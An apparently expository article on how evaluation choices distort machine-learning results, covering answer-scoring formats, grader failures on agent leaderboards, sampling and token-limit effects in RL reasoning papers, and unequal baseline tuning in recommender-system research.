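Here $o$ is an option and $o_t$ is its $t$-th token. Researchers can use this method on models that cannot follow instructions, but it does poorly on questions such as "Which of the following is true?"

Chandak and colleagues compared these methods with a model's ability to solve the same MATH problems without options. Ordinary multiple choice agreed only weakly (π = 0.26), and cloze scoring hardly at all (π = 0.07). In 85% of the multiple-choice disagreements, the model picked the right option but could not produce the answer itself. One reason is that options contain clues. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to guess MMLU-Pro answers from the options alone, and it got 41% right, compared with 10% by chance.

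Removing the multiple-choice options and having a language model compare the written answers with the gold answers changed the ranking of 17 models. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while R1-Distill Llama 70B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. Using a different model to do the comparison hardly affected the ranking. This was a re-run, however, because the models had to answer a new prompt. The test also shrank by more than half, since many questions make no sense without their options.

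### One test, 26 harnesses

Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, measured the combined effect of these choices. Each of twelve open models from four families answered the same 3,679 four-option questions from the ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA benchmarks under 26 harness configurations. In 24 of them, which combined four prompt formats with six option orders, the model wrote an answer. The other two used cloze scoring. The models always chose their most probable next token, so random sampling could not cause any differences.

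The abstract reports that gemma4-31b scores between 31% and 89% depending only on the harness, and that four of the 12 models come first under at least one configuration. The list of winners shows how much weight these claims can bear:

| Configurations | First place | Winner's score | Lead in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 with plain letters | gemma4-31b in all 6 | 87.3–88.6% | 158–206 |
| 6 with letters in parentheses | gemma4-31b in all 6 | 81.5–82.5% | 187–240 |
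| 6 with an added instruction, also with letters | gemma4-31b in 4, qwen3-14b in 2 | 74.2–75.4% | 7–27 |
| 6 with digits | qwen3-14b in all 6 | 60.1–62.8% | 91–292 |
| 2 with cloze scoring | llama3.3-70b and mixtral-8x7b, one each | 60.5–61.0% | 1 and 3 |

Two models win all 24 configurations in which the models write their answers. The other two winners appear only under cloze scoring, with leads of one question and three questions out of 3,679. Parupudi admits that the order of those two is down to chance. One of them also loses first place when TruthfulQA is excluded. It is therefore more accurate to say that two models win, depending on the labels, than that four of 12 do. Still, mixtral-8x7b competes for first place under cloze scoring, though it ranks eleventh of 12 in the standard configuration (plain letters in the original order).

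Much of gemma4-31b's wide score range does not depend on cloze scoring. With digits and one of the shuffled orders, the runner-up scored 52.5%, so gemma4-31b, which ranked lower, scored no more than that. Its best score is 88.6%, so at least 36 of the 58 points between its highest and lowest scores would remain if both cloze configurations were removed. Parupudi doesn't say which configuration produced the lowest score, 31%, but it was probably one of the two cloze configurations, where the model ranked ninth and tenth. With the options in their original order, it scored at least 41% in every written format.

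The scores with digits may be unreliable. Ten of the 12 models score at least 64% in the standard configuration, but none scores above 63% with digits. Numbering the options is unlikely to reduce a model's knowledge. The harness cuts off each response after eight tokens and marks it wrong unless it contains a separate digit from 1 to 4, so a model that starts with a full sentence or repeats the option's text may be marked wrong even when it picks the right option. Parupudi recorded how often the parser found no answer but left the analysis for later work. Without that analysis, the switch from gemma4-31b to qwen3-14b may show only which model is better at replying with a bare digit. Evaluators would normally read some outputs before publishing if the best score dropped by 25 points after such a change.

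#### What can be read from the stable questions

Parupudi also argues that neighbouring models on the leaderboard are tied on the questions that both answer "stably". A model answers a question stably if it is right under all 26 configurations or wrong under all 26. Of the 11 neighbouring pairs, five agree on every such question and four disagree on one. Unstable questions account for 95.7% of the average gap between neighbours.

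Most of this follows from the definition of a stable question. Such a question separates two models only if one is right all 26 times and the other is wrong all 26 times. Even a model that guessed at random would have only a $0.75^{26}$ chance, or about 0.06%, of being wrong every time. gemma4-31b gets 98% of the questions right at least once, so at most 2% can be stably wrong for it. The pairs share only 72 to 336 stable questions, and two models of quite different ability would look tied on them. Parupudi claims only that the stable questions cannot establish the models' order, not that the models are equally good.

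In the standard configuration, the models get 75% of the questions right on average. They get 60% right under all six orders of the options, 40% under all four written formats, and only 31% under both cloze configurations as well as the standard one. Authors therefore most need to report whether the harness reads the answer or measures likelihood, and according to Parupudi they often leave this out.

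Even without the cloze results, model rankings depend on the configuration. The models gemma4-12b and qwen3-14b, which score almost the same in the standard configuration, change order in 21 of the 26 configurations. Rankings are less stable on a shorter test. With 100 randomly chosen questions, about five models come first under at least one configuration, compared with four on the full set.

### Agents whose grader never ran

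An agent is a system that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. Evaluating one requires a simulated environment, so much more can go wrong than when comparing two strings. A shared leaderboard is meant to help by running all agents through the same harness, as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) does for several benchmarks. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recomputed parts of HAL from its published files and found that its agents had not been graded equally.

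The clearest case is TAU-bench Airline, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent handles a simulated customer's flight bookings. The benchmark grades each attempt by comparing the final state of the bookings database with the state that a reference solution produces. HAL ran nine models with both Tool-Calling, an agent design written for this benchmark, and the Generalist, a design meant to work on many. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, Liu found that the Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling. A reader might conclude that general-purpose agents do much worse on specialised tasks than agents built for them.

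The grader runs only after an episode formally ends, either because the agent transfers the customer to a human or because the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The Generalist tends to send a closing message and quit. The customer usually doesn't reply with the stop signal, so the grader doesn't run and the harness records a zero. The grader ran in 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's.

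Liu replayed the agents' stored actions in the benchmark's environment and applied its own grading rule to the missing episodes. Over all its runs, the Generalist's accuracy on the 41 tasks rose from 30% to 43%, and the 13-point gap between the designs became a tie. The results by model are less tidy:

| Model | Tool-Calling, all graded | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all graded |
|---|---|---|---|
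| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% | 10% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |

The ranking of the two designs reverses for only one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Generalist is still behind for seven of the nine models, and its large lead with Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributes to the overall tie. Each Generalist score is based on 40 to 82 episodes and has a standard error of roughly 5 to 8 points, so most of the remaining gaps could be due to chance.

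The 43% also needs a caveat, because most of the gain comes from tasks that only require looking something up. An agent passes these if it leaves the database unchanged, even if it does nothing. Tool-Calling had already benefited from that rule, so it is fair to apply it to both designs, but passing such a task proves little. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist rose from 28% to 33%. The agent had made the required change in all 23 episodes that newly passed, so HAL had recorded solved tasks as failures.

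Liu found two further errors in HAL's files. In 44 of the 94 leaderboard rows that could be checked, the harness counted the cost of running the agent twice, because it logged some model calls at two levels and added them up. One run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. Other rows were correct, so the error distorted the comparison of agents by price.

The other error affects anyone who wants to re-score stored outputs. To find the correct final state, the grader runs the reference solution in the same environment the agent used, and the harness saved those steps as if the agent had taken them. The grader's steps appear in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools, but the file shows a complete correct solution. To remove the grader's steps, Liu had to match each action with the model's original output. This took two attempts because the first published analysis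 missed 73 episodes in which the grader had run.

### When the grader changes version

Liu also looked at how changes to the grading code affect scores on τ²-bench, a successor to TAU-bench that lets users regrade old episodes with new code. Three updates had quite different effects.

1. **Banking tasks.** The developers announced the update, warned that old and new scores were not comparable and published both sets. The corrections only raised scores in the episodes that Liu regraded. They still reversed four of the 136 pairwise orderings among 17 submissions and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.
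2. **Airline tasks.** An update changed the grading criteria for 14 of 50 tasks. The developers listed the changes but gave no warning about comparability. Liu regraded 800 old episodes, and 77 verdicts changed, some in each direction. Scores moved by between −7 and +2.5 points, which reversed the order of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
3. **Telecom tasks.** The regrading program failed to recognise the type of agent in four files and rebuilt the environment without some of its tools. It printed warnings about individual actions but carried on and reported scores that were 59 to 82 points too low. One fell from 0.99 to 0.17.

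The telecom error is so large that an attentive reader might notice it, but the airline update is more dangerous because a shift of a few points looks like an ordinary difference between models.

Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. The maintainers reproduced all of them and added notes to the leaderboard in early October. On the airline page, they now describe the Generalist's scores as a lower bound that is not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's, and they explain the double counting in the cost notes. As of 3 November, they had not recalculated the costs or corrected the archived files, so people who download the data without visiting the website may never see the warnings. The developers of τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's report by then, and a volunteer's fix for the telecom error was still awaiting approval. The latest major release of τ²-bench does, however,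 keep its results on a separate page from older ones.

Liu suggests that leaderboards print beside each score the share of episodes the grader processed and the version of the grading code. For the Generalist, "30% accuracy, 51% graded" would have stopped a reader from drawing the wrong conclusion. By the bound for missing items, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 30% to 79%.

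## The same run conditions: prompts, sampling and token limits

Two teams can use the same questions, metric and grader and still get different scores for the same model, because they ran it differently. This is best documented for mathematical reasoning models, which write out a long solution before they answer. Many of those from 2024 and 2025 were trained by reinforcement learning (RL), usually with rewards from a program that checks the final answers.

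Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, compiled the settings behind the published scores of 21 such models on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition questions:

| Setting | What it controls | Values in the original papers |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Prompt format, software and grading | Seven named programs, plus custom code for four models |
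| Temperature | How random the choice of each token is | 0, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.7 |
| Top-p | How many unlikely tokens the software rules out | 0.8, 0.95 or 1 |
| Token limit | How long an output can get | From 3,000 to 32,768 |
| Number of runs | How many attempts the score averages | From 1 to 64 |

Temperature works as follows. A language model gives every possible next token $i$ a number $z_i$, which the software turns into a probability:

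$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If one token is three times as probable as another at temperature $T = 1$, it is nine times as probable at $T = 0.5$. At $T = 0$, the software always picks the most probable token.

### How far one model's score can move

At temperatures above 0, the output also depends on the random seed, a number that determines the software's random choices. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the seed. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and up to 13 on AMC 2023, which has 40 questions.

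Large swings are normal on such short tests. If a model solves question $i$ with probability $p_i$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average of these probabilities, the standard deviation of its score in a single run of $n$ questions is

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}{n}}$$

For a model that averages 30% on 30 questions, the standard deviation between runs can be at most 8.4 points. It is usually lower, because a model solves some questions nearly every time and others almost never. Hochlehnert and colleagues describe their 5 to 15 points as standard deviations, but on 30 questions the standard deviation cannot exceed 9.1 points, whatever the model's average. The 15 points are more likely the gap between the best and worst run.

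Averaging $K$ runs divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{K}$, so ten runs reduce a standard deviation of 5 points to 1.6. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for tests this small.

Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 also moved the models' average scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved them by up to 8. Higher temperatures tended to give better but less stable scores. Switching between two harnesses left one model's score at 26.6 but changed another's by 4.5 points (22.2 versus 17.7).

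Hardware can also affect scores. Across five computer clusters with different chips, one model's average AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8 points and another's by up to 6. Chips can round intermediate results differently, which may change which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model picks, and therefore the rest of the solution. However, random variation alone would typically produce a gap of about four points between the best and worst of five ten-run averages, so the hardware probably accounts for less than 8 points.

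A paper and its public code may also give different settings. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce LeWorldModel, a system that plans its actions with a learned model of its surroundings. The original paper's appendix gives the distance to the goals as 100 steps, but its code uses 25. The same trained system reached 94% of its goals at 25 steps and 20% at 100, so only the code's setting comes close to the published result of about 87%.

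### A common re-run

Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-ran the models on rented machines of one type, with one harness and one grader. They averaged ten runs on the three smallest tests and three on the others. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B and six of the models that other teams made from it with RL (MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, and ± gives the standard deviation of single runs):

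| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 84.1 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 |

The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10 to 15% on AIME and two other tests. In the re-run, their models were only 0.2 to 2.6 points ahead of the starting model on AIME 2024. With ten runs for each model, the standard error of Open-RS2's lead is $\sqrt{(4.8^2 + 7.7^2)/10} \approx 2.9$ points, so luck could easily explain its 2.6-point lead. DeepScaleR's lead of 8.3 points is more than three standard errors, and it has a similar lead on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues describe it as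 the only model in this group with robust gains.

They judge two of the other models more strictly than their results support. They find no significant improvement for STILL-3, but its six-point gain on AIME 2024 is 2.6 standard errors. They also suspect that FastCuRL's developers overfitted to older tests, because its improvement was not significant on AIME 2025, but its gain there is 4.7 points, or 2.3 standard errors. This may be partly because their main chart compares the gains with the spread of the starting model's scores, although a ten-run average varies only about a third as much as a single run.

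However, these standard errors cover only the variation between runs. A six-point lead on AIME amounts to about two questions, and STILL-3's lead shrinks to 1.7 points on the 2025 questions.

#### A second team's re-run

Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, ran some of the same models again. They averaged 32 attempts per question and gave all models the same budget. Their AIME 2024 scores are close to the first re-run and below the published ones:

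| Model | Published | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

Open-RS3's published score of 46.7% equals 14 correct answers out of 30, which suggests a single run, although Hochlehnert and colleagues list 32 runs for it. A lucky run alone is unlikely to explain the score, which is more than three standard deviations above the average in the first re-run. The developers may also have picked the best of several saved versions of the model.

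Published scores can be higher or lower than re-run scores. Tu and colleagues make 14 such comparisons across several tests, and the published score is higher in eight and lower in six. For one model, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, the re-run score was 6.4 points higher than the published one on AMC 2023 but 8.7 points lower on Minerva, another mathematics test. Averaging many attempts makes a score more stable but does not raise it on average, so Tu and colleagues can't be right to blame STILL-3's drop partly on the original team's averaging of 64 attempts.

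#### What held up

RL improved base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Three RL methods raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3 to between 76.5 and 79.4. The version that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions scored 82.9, so Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that such training remains superior. In their AIME 2024 results, however, all three RL versions scored higher than the developers' version, with between 22.7 and 30.7 compared with 15.7. On AIME 2025, none of the three was clearly better than the base model.

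Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written solutions, also improved scores on both tests. OpenThinker, made by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, scored 30.5 on AIME 2024 and 26.0 on AIME 2025, up from 12.3 and 7.3. These results don't show that imitation works better than RL in general, because OpenThinker learned from a stronger model and could write up to 32,768 tokens, while the models based on Qwen2.5-Math were limited to 4,096.

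All of these models are small and date from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts on particular training methods may be out of date.

### When the starting model scores too low

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu used some scores from this re-run in their critique of seven RL papers. The most surprising of the seven, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards decided by a simulated coin toss. The model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, from 49.4 to 70.8. Training with correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, so the coin tosses seemed to work almost as well.

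In the re-run, however, the untrained model scored 64.3. If that is the right starting point, 14.9 of the 21.4 points come from a low baseline and only 6.5 from training. Another experiment in the same paper rewarded any answer in the required format, right or wrong. The model trained this way ended at 63.2, slightly below the untrained model in the re-run.

In the comments under the critique, a reader objected that a better setup might raise the trained model's score as well. Only three of the four numbers needed for a fair comparison exist:

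| | Setup of Shao and colleagues | Setup of the re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.4 | 64.3 |
| After random rewards | 70.8 | Not measured |

If the missing score is 85.7, the gain of 21.4 points holds under both setups, but if it is 70.8, the gain in the better setup is only 6.5 points. To find out, somebody has to run both models under the same setup. The critique compares scores from different setups, just as a results table with copied scores does.

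Chandak and colleagues agreed that it would be best to run every model under one setup but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. They also said that two other papers report a score of about 64 for the untrained model. The official score of 55.4 that the reader had mentioned was for the full MATH benchmark, not MATH-500. Chandak and colleagues mainly argued that if a change of settings can raise accuracy, a higher score after RL doesn't prove better reasoning. The reader accepted this but took the exchange to mean only that the papers' evidence was insufficient, not that their conclusions were wrong.

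The re-run has no score for the model trained with random rewards, but other results give some indirect evidence. If the full 21.4-point gain carried over, that model would score 85.7, higher than every version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the re-run, including the developers' own. The three versions trained with correct rewards scored 76.5 to 79.4 in the re-run, and Shao and colleagues got 78.5 with correct rewards in their setup. The re-run's better setup therefore seems to help the untrained model much more than trained ones, so the gain from random rewards is probably closer to 6.5 points than to 21.4.

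Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in another of the seven papers, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, raised the MATH-500 score of the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0 to 73.6 by training it on a single problem. In the re-run, the untrained model scored 51.7. Wang and colleagues had used the Qwen developers' own evaluation code, so official code does not guarantee a fair baseline. They acknowledge that better formatting may account for most of the improvement from some training problems, and that it explains a large part of the gain from training on their full dataset.

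A team can even compare its trained model with the wrong starting model. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) reports that its team had mistakenly used an earlier version of the starting model. The correction reduced the gain on AIME 2025 from 40.00 points to 1.46 and turned a loss of 0.78 points on MMLU into a gain of 9.47. Nearly all the baseline scores had matched the expected ones, so they did not reveal the mistake. The team found it only because they had recorded which model file each run used.

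### The criticised authors' answer and later tests

Shao and colleagues tested the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five prompts in an appendix to their paper:

| Prompt | MATH-500 score | Answers the grader could read |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4 | 78.9% |
| A short label, "Math Problem" | 55.8 | 72.1% |
| The prompt from SimpleRL-Zoo, another RL project | 63.2 | 85.4% |
| The prompt from Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6 | 93.1% |
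| Latin placeholder text | 68.8 | 84.1% |

The model scores lowest with the prompt its developers recommend and highest with a passage of "Lorem ipsum", meaningless Latin placeholder text. This passage raised the score by 19.4 points without any training, almost as much as the coin tosses did.

Formatting explains only part of this, since the prompt with the most readable answers came third. (In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) traced 82% of four RL-trained models' apparent gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics to answer format.) Shao and colleagues suggest that the model does better when it writes Python code in its reasoning, even though it cannot run the code. Random rewards raised the share of solutions with code from 65% to over 90%. An opening sentence that told the untrained model to use Python raised its score to 64.4.

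The Spurious Rewards team also trained the model under each prompt, and it ended at similar scores with the first three prompts in the table. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the team concludes that its results are robust across prompts, but concedes that sensitivity to prompts makes baseline scores from different papers less comparable. Random rewards may well produce some gain with each prompt, but the size of the gain depends on the prompt. If a prompt raises the starting score by 13.8 points and training ends at the same score, the gain is 13.8 points smaller.

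This is close to the test the reader asked for, but Shao and colleagues trained and tested each version with the same prompt, whereas the reader wanted one trained model tested under both setups. The follow-up post links to released models, which should make that test possible.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the random-reward training in the original setup and again found a clear gain. It then tested the untrained model at a temperature of 0 without its chat template, the markers that present a question as part of a conversation. The untrained model scored about as high as the trained one. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, this supports the claim by Chandak and colleagues that better settings can replace the training.

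A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), describes a further issue with this model, which had probably seen many of the MATH-500 problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a test without this contamination, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

According to the review, the cause of the random-reward gains is an open question, partly because the studies differ in prompts, models and training details. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), a later study of random rewards, also warns that prompt format can shift the baseline substantially. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several such surprising claims and found that many hold only when the model is already good at the task, whereas ordinary RL also worked on harder tasks.

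The two sides now largely agree. In the February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues still report a gain of 21.4 points but state that such gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability. The conference version recommends training with random rewards as a control.

### Token limits and the number of attempts

A model that reaches the token limit before it gives an answer scores zero on that question, however good its reasoning was. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, therefore splits a score into two factors:

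$$\text{score} = \text{share of outputs finished in time} \times \text{share of finished outputs that are right}$$

Suppose an untrained model finishes 50% of its solutions within the token limit and a trained one finishes 80%, and that 80% of the finished solutions are right in both cases. The scores are then 40% and 64%. The trained model leads by 24 points, although its finished solutions are no more accurate.

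Yang ran 20 released RL models and their starting models under identical conditions on physics and mathematics problems. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in scores came from finishing within the limit. On problems where the RL models had an advantage at 4,000 tokens, the RL models scored 68% and the starting models scored 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80%.

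A smaller gain remained when the starting models had enough tokens to finish their solutions. Sixteen of the 20 RL models had trained with token limits that their starting models rarely reached. All 16 got a higher share of their finished physics solutions right than their starting models did, which added 3.2 points to the score on average. Open-RS3, one of the other four, improved by only 0.3 points in total, too little to distinguish from zero, which fits its results in the two earlier re-runs.

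A low token limit can also hide an improvement, because RL sometimes teaches a model to write longer solutions. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, one starting model finished 98% of its solutions, but its RL version, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, finished 65%. Yang recommends comparing the two models at a limit no lower than the one used in training.

Token limits still affect the scores of newer systems. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), AI agents train small models. The organisers then put these models through the same RL stage and the same tests, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. A model built by an agent running on Kimi K3 exceeded the limit in 78% of its outputs on AMC, and each of those outputs scored zero. The agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 had taught its model to finish its reasoning. The zeros are a fair result if the agents knew the limit in advance, but otherwise the test partly measures which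 model happened to write less.

The number of attempts at each question also affects the score. Tu and colleagues criticise comparisons that give the trained model many attempts at each question and the starting model only one or a few. A model that solves a question 30% of the time has a 94% chance ($1 - 0.7^8$) of solving it at least once in eight attempts. Much of a trained model's lead in such a comparison can therefore come from its extra attempts.

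### Identical settings, or each system at its best?

The obvious remedy is to run every system with identical settings, but the choice of settings can decide the winner. Suppose that two systems score as follows with two prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 | 70 |
| System B | 66 | 64 |

B leads by six points with prompt 1, and A leads by six with prompt 2. If each system gets the prompt on which it scores higher, A leads by four. An author who wants B to win can use prompt 1 for both and truthfully report that the conditions were identical.

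Shared settings can also favour one system unintentionally. With Qwen's default prompt for both models, training with random rewards raised the score by 21.4 points, mainly because that prompt suits the untrained model so badly. Some settings cannot be shared. Models based on Qwen2.5-Math can handle only about 4,000 tokens, so they cannot use a limit of 32,768, but a limit of 4,096 for every model would severely disadvantage those that write long solutions.

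Running each system at its best settings also has problems, because the result depends on how thoroughly someone searched for them. Few researchers would have thought to try Latin placeholder text, which raised the untrained model's score to within two points of that of the model trained on random rewards. Authors are also likely to search longer for settings that suit their own system, just as they may put more effort into tuning it during training.

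The winner's curse affects the choice of settings too. Suppose that a team tries 11 temperatures on AIME with one run each, that the temperature makes no real difference, and that the standard deviation of a run's score is 5 points. The best of the 11 scores will be about 8 points too high on average. If the team averages ten runs at each temperature, the best average will still be about 2.5 points too high. To avoid this bias, the team can choose the temperature using other questions, such as those from an earlier year's competition, before it runs the test.

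Hochlehnert and colleagues used the same hardware, harness and grader for all models, but tuned temperature and top-p separately for each model and used its expected chat template. They recommend keeping a model's settings fixed across all tests, which leaves less room for lucky choices on any one test. Where a model allowed it, they set the token limit high enough to avoid cutting off solutions.

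This mixture suits the question of whether training improved a model's reasoning. Changing the prompt or temperature takes almost no effort, so training should at least produce a model that beats the starting model at good settings. A company whose budget allows only 4,000 tokens per answer has a different question. It should give every candidate that limit, even if a losing model would have won with a higher one. It should also choose the best prompt for each model, because it can do the same in deployment.

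## The same effort: retraining and tuning earlier methods

Changing a prompt or a temperature takes minutes, but many papers compare methods that must first be trained on the benchmark's own data. Their scores also depend on settings chosen before training, called hyperparameters, such as the size of the model and how fast and how long it learns. Researchers tune these settings by training the method with many combinations and measuring each on validation data, a part of the data held back for this purpose. They score only the best combination on the test items.

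Researchers give a new method and a baseline equal effort when they search equally hard for good settings for each, train both on the same data and allow both the same amount of computing. Unequal effort can make a comparison unfair even when the samples, metric, grading and run conditions all match.

### What a search is worth

Suppose that two methods are equally good, and that for each of them a random combination of settings gives a score with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 2. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of $k$ combinations will on average score

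$$70 + 2\,m_k, \qquad m_1 = 0, \quad m_3 \approx 0.85, \quad m_{50} \approx 2.25$$

Authors who try 50 combinations of settings for their own method and run the baseline once with its defaults will report about 74.5 for their method and 70 for the baseline. Better settings usually keep their advantage on new test items, so this lead is not the winner's curse. But the baseline would have gained just as much from the same search, so the lead doesn't show that the new method is better.

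Settings copied from another paper are little better than defaults if that paper used other data. An old recommendation method called ItemKNN shows why. It suggests items similar to those a user has already chosen, and it treats two items as similar if the same people chose both. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, give the formula as

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{r}_i \cdot \mathbf{r}_j}{\lVert \mathbf{r}_i \rVert\,\lVert \mathbf{r}_j \rVert + h}$$

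where $\mathbf{r}_i$ records which users chose item $i$, and $h$ is a setting known as the shrink term. With $h = 0$, two obscure films that one and the same person watched have a similarity of 1, while two films with 100 viewers each, 50 of them shared, have only 0.5. With $h = 10$, the similarities are 0.09 and 0.45, so the order reverses. How large $h$ should be depends on how many rarely chosen items the dataset contains.

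One paper examined by Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues compared its new method with a version of ItemKNN that had no shrink term. Another tuned only the number of similar items that ItemKNN uses. A third took the settings for two baselines from the paper that introduced them. In each case, readers see a familiar name in the table and assume that the method itself is worse.

Giving every method the same hyperparameter value doesn't tune them equally, because the best value can differ between methods. Many recommenders describe each user and item by a list of numbers, called an embedding, and papers often fix its length at around 64 "for fair comparison". But *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress* (Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) cites work showing that iALS, a method from 2008, competes with much newer ones when its embeddings have thousands of numbers.

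It is also unclear whether tuning methods "equally hard" should mean giving them the same number of trials or the same computing time. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2021) reports that training DMF, a neural method, took almost five days on one dataset, while training iALS on the same dataset took four minutes. At that rate, fifty trials would take about 250 days for DMF and a little over three hours for iALS. With equal computing time, iALS could have about 1,800 trials for every DMF trial. Most studies count trials and cap the time, which is a reasonable compromise, although a method with many settings needs more trials than one with two.

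Some authors also tune on the test items. Benigni and colleagues cite a survey in which 37% of recommender papers did so. If authors tune only the new method this way, its score is inflated relative to the baseline's.

### Neural recommenders from 2015 to 2018

Recommender systems are the best-studied case. In the usual task, a system takes each user's past choices as input and returns a ranked list of $n$ further items. Researchers then compare the list with choices they had hidden from the system. Recall is the share of a user's hidden items that appear on the list. NDCG also gives more credit when those items are near the top.

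For the 2019 study, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues went through the proceedings of four leading conferences and found 18 papers that proposed neural networks for this task. If code or data were missing, they wrote to the authors and waited 30 days. They could reproduce seven. They ran those seven with the settings that the original authors had published, and tuned several simple methods with 35 trials each. Six of the seven often lost to a simple method. Here are five of the seven, each on one dataset:

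| New method | Dataset and metric | Its score | Best simple method | SLIM, a linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMN | Pinterest, hit rate in top 5 | 0.687 | 0.702 | Not reported |
| MCRec | MovieLens 100K, precision in top 10 | 0.308 | 0.333 | Not reported |
| CVAE | CiteULike-a, recall in top 50 | 0.077 | 0.184 | Not reported |
| NeuMF | MovieLens 1M, hit rate in top 10 | 0.712 | 0.672 | 0.716 |
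| Mult-VAE | Netflix, recall in top 20 | 0.263 | 0.220 | 0.255 |

Simple methods do not always beat NeuMF. On MovieLens, NeuMF clearly beats them and loses to SLIM by only 0.4 points, though it takes four hours to train, compared with four minutes for SLIM. On its other dataset, NeuMF does lose to simple methods.

CVAE shows how a published ranking can be right and still mislead. Its authors had reported that it beats an earlier neural method, CDL, and in the re-run it always did. But a tuned version of ItemKNN that also uses the items' content found more than twice as many of the hidden items as CVAE in lists of 50. The progress from CDL to CVAE was real, but both were behind a method that neither paper's readers had reason to think about. (On longer lists, CVAE did beat the simple methods on two datasets.)

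The 2021 study extended this to 26 papers and gave each baseline 50 trials. Its best-known result is that 11 of 12 neural methods lost to simpler ones. That figure is easy to misread as "11 of 12 could not be reproduced", but whether a published score comes back is a separate matter from whether the method's lead survives a tuned baseline. The 26 papers divide like this:

| What happened | Papers |
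|---|---|
| No usable code or data, so nobody could test the method | 14 |
| The method ran but did not give exactly the published scores, and it lost to tuned baselines | 3 |
| The method could be re-run without that problem, and it lost to tuned baselines | 8 |
| The published scores returned on two of three datasets, and the method clearly won on one | 1 |

The 14 untested methods may be good or bad. The three whose scores could not be reproduced may have suffered from a mistake in either team's code. The eight are the real evidence about effort, because their problem was usually the methods they had been compared with. They did not lose on every dataset, though. CDL and CVAE, for instance, each kept their lead on one very sparse dataset.

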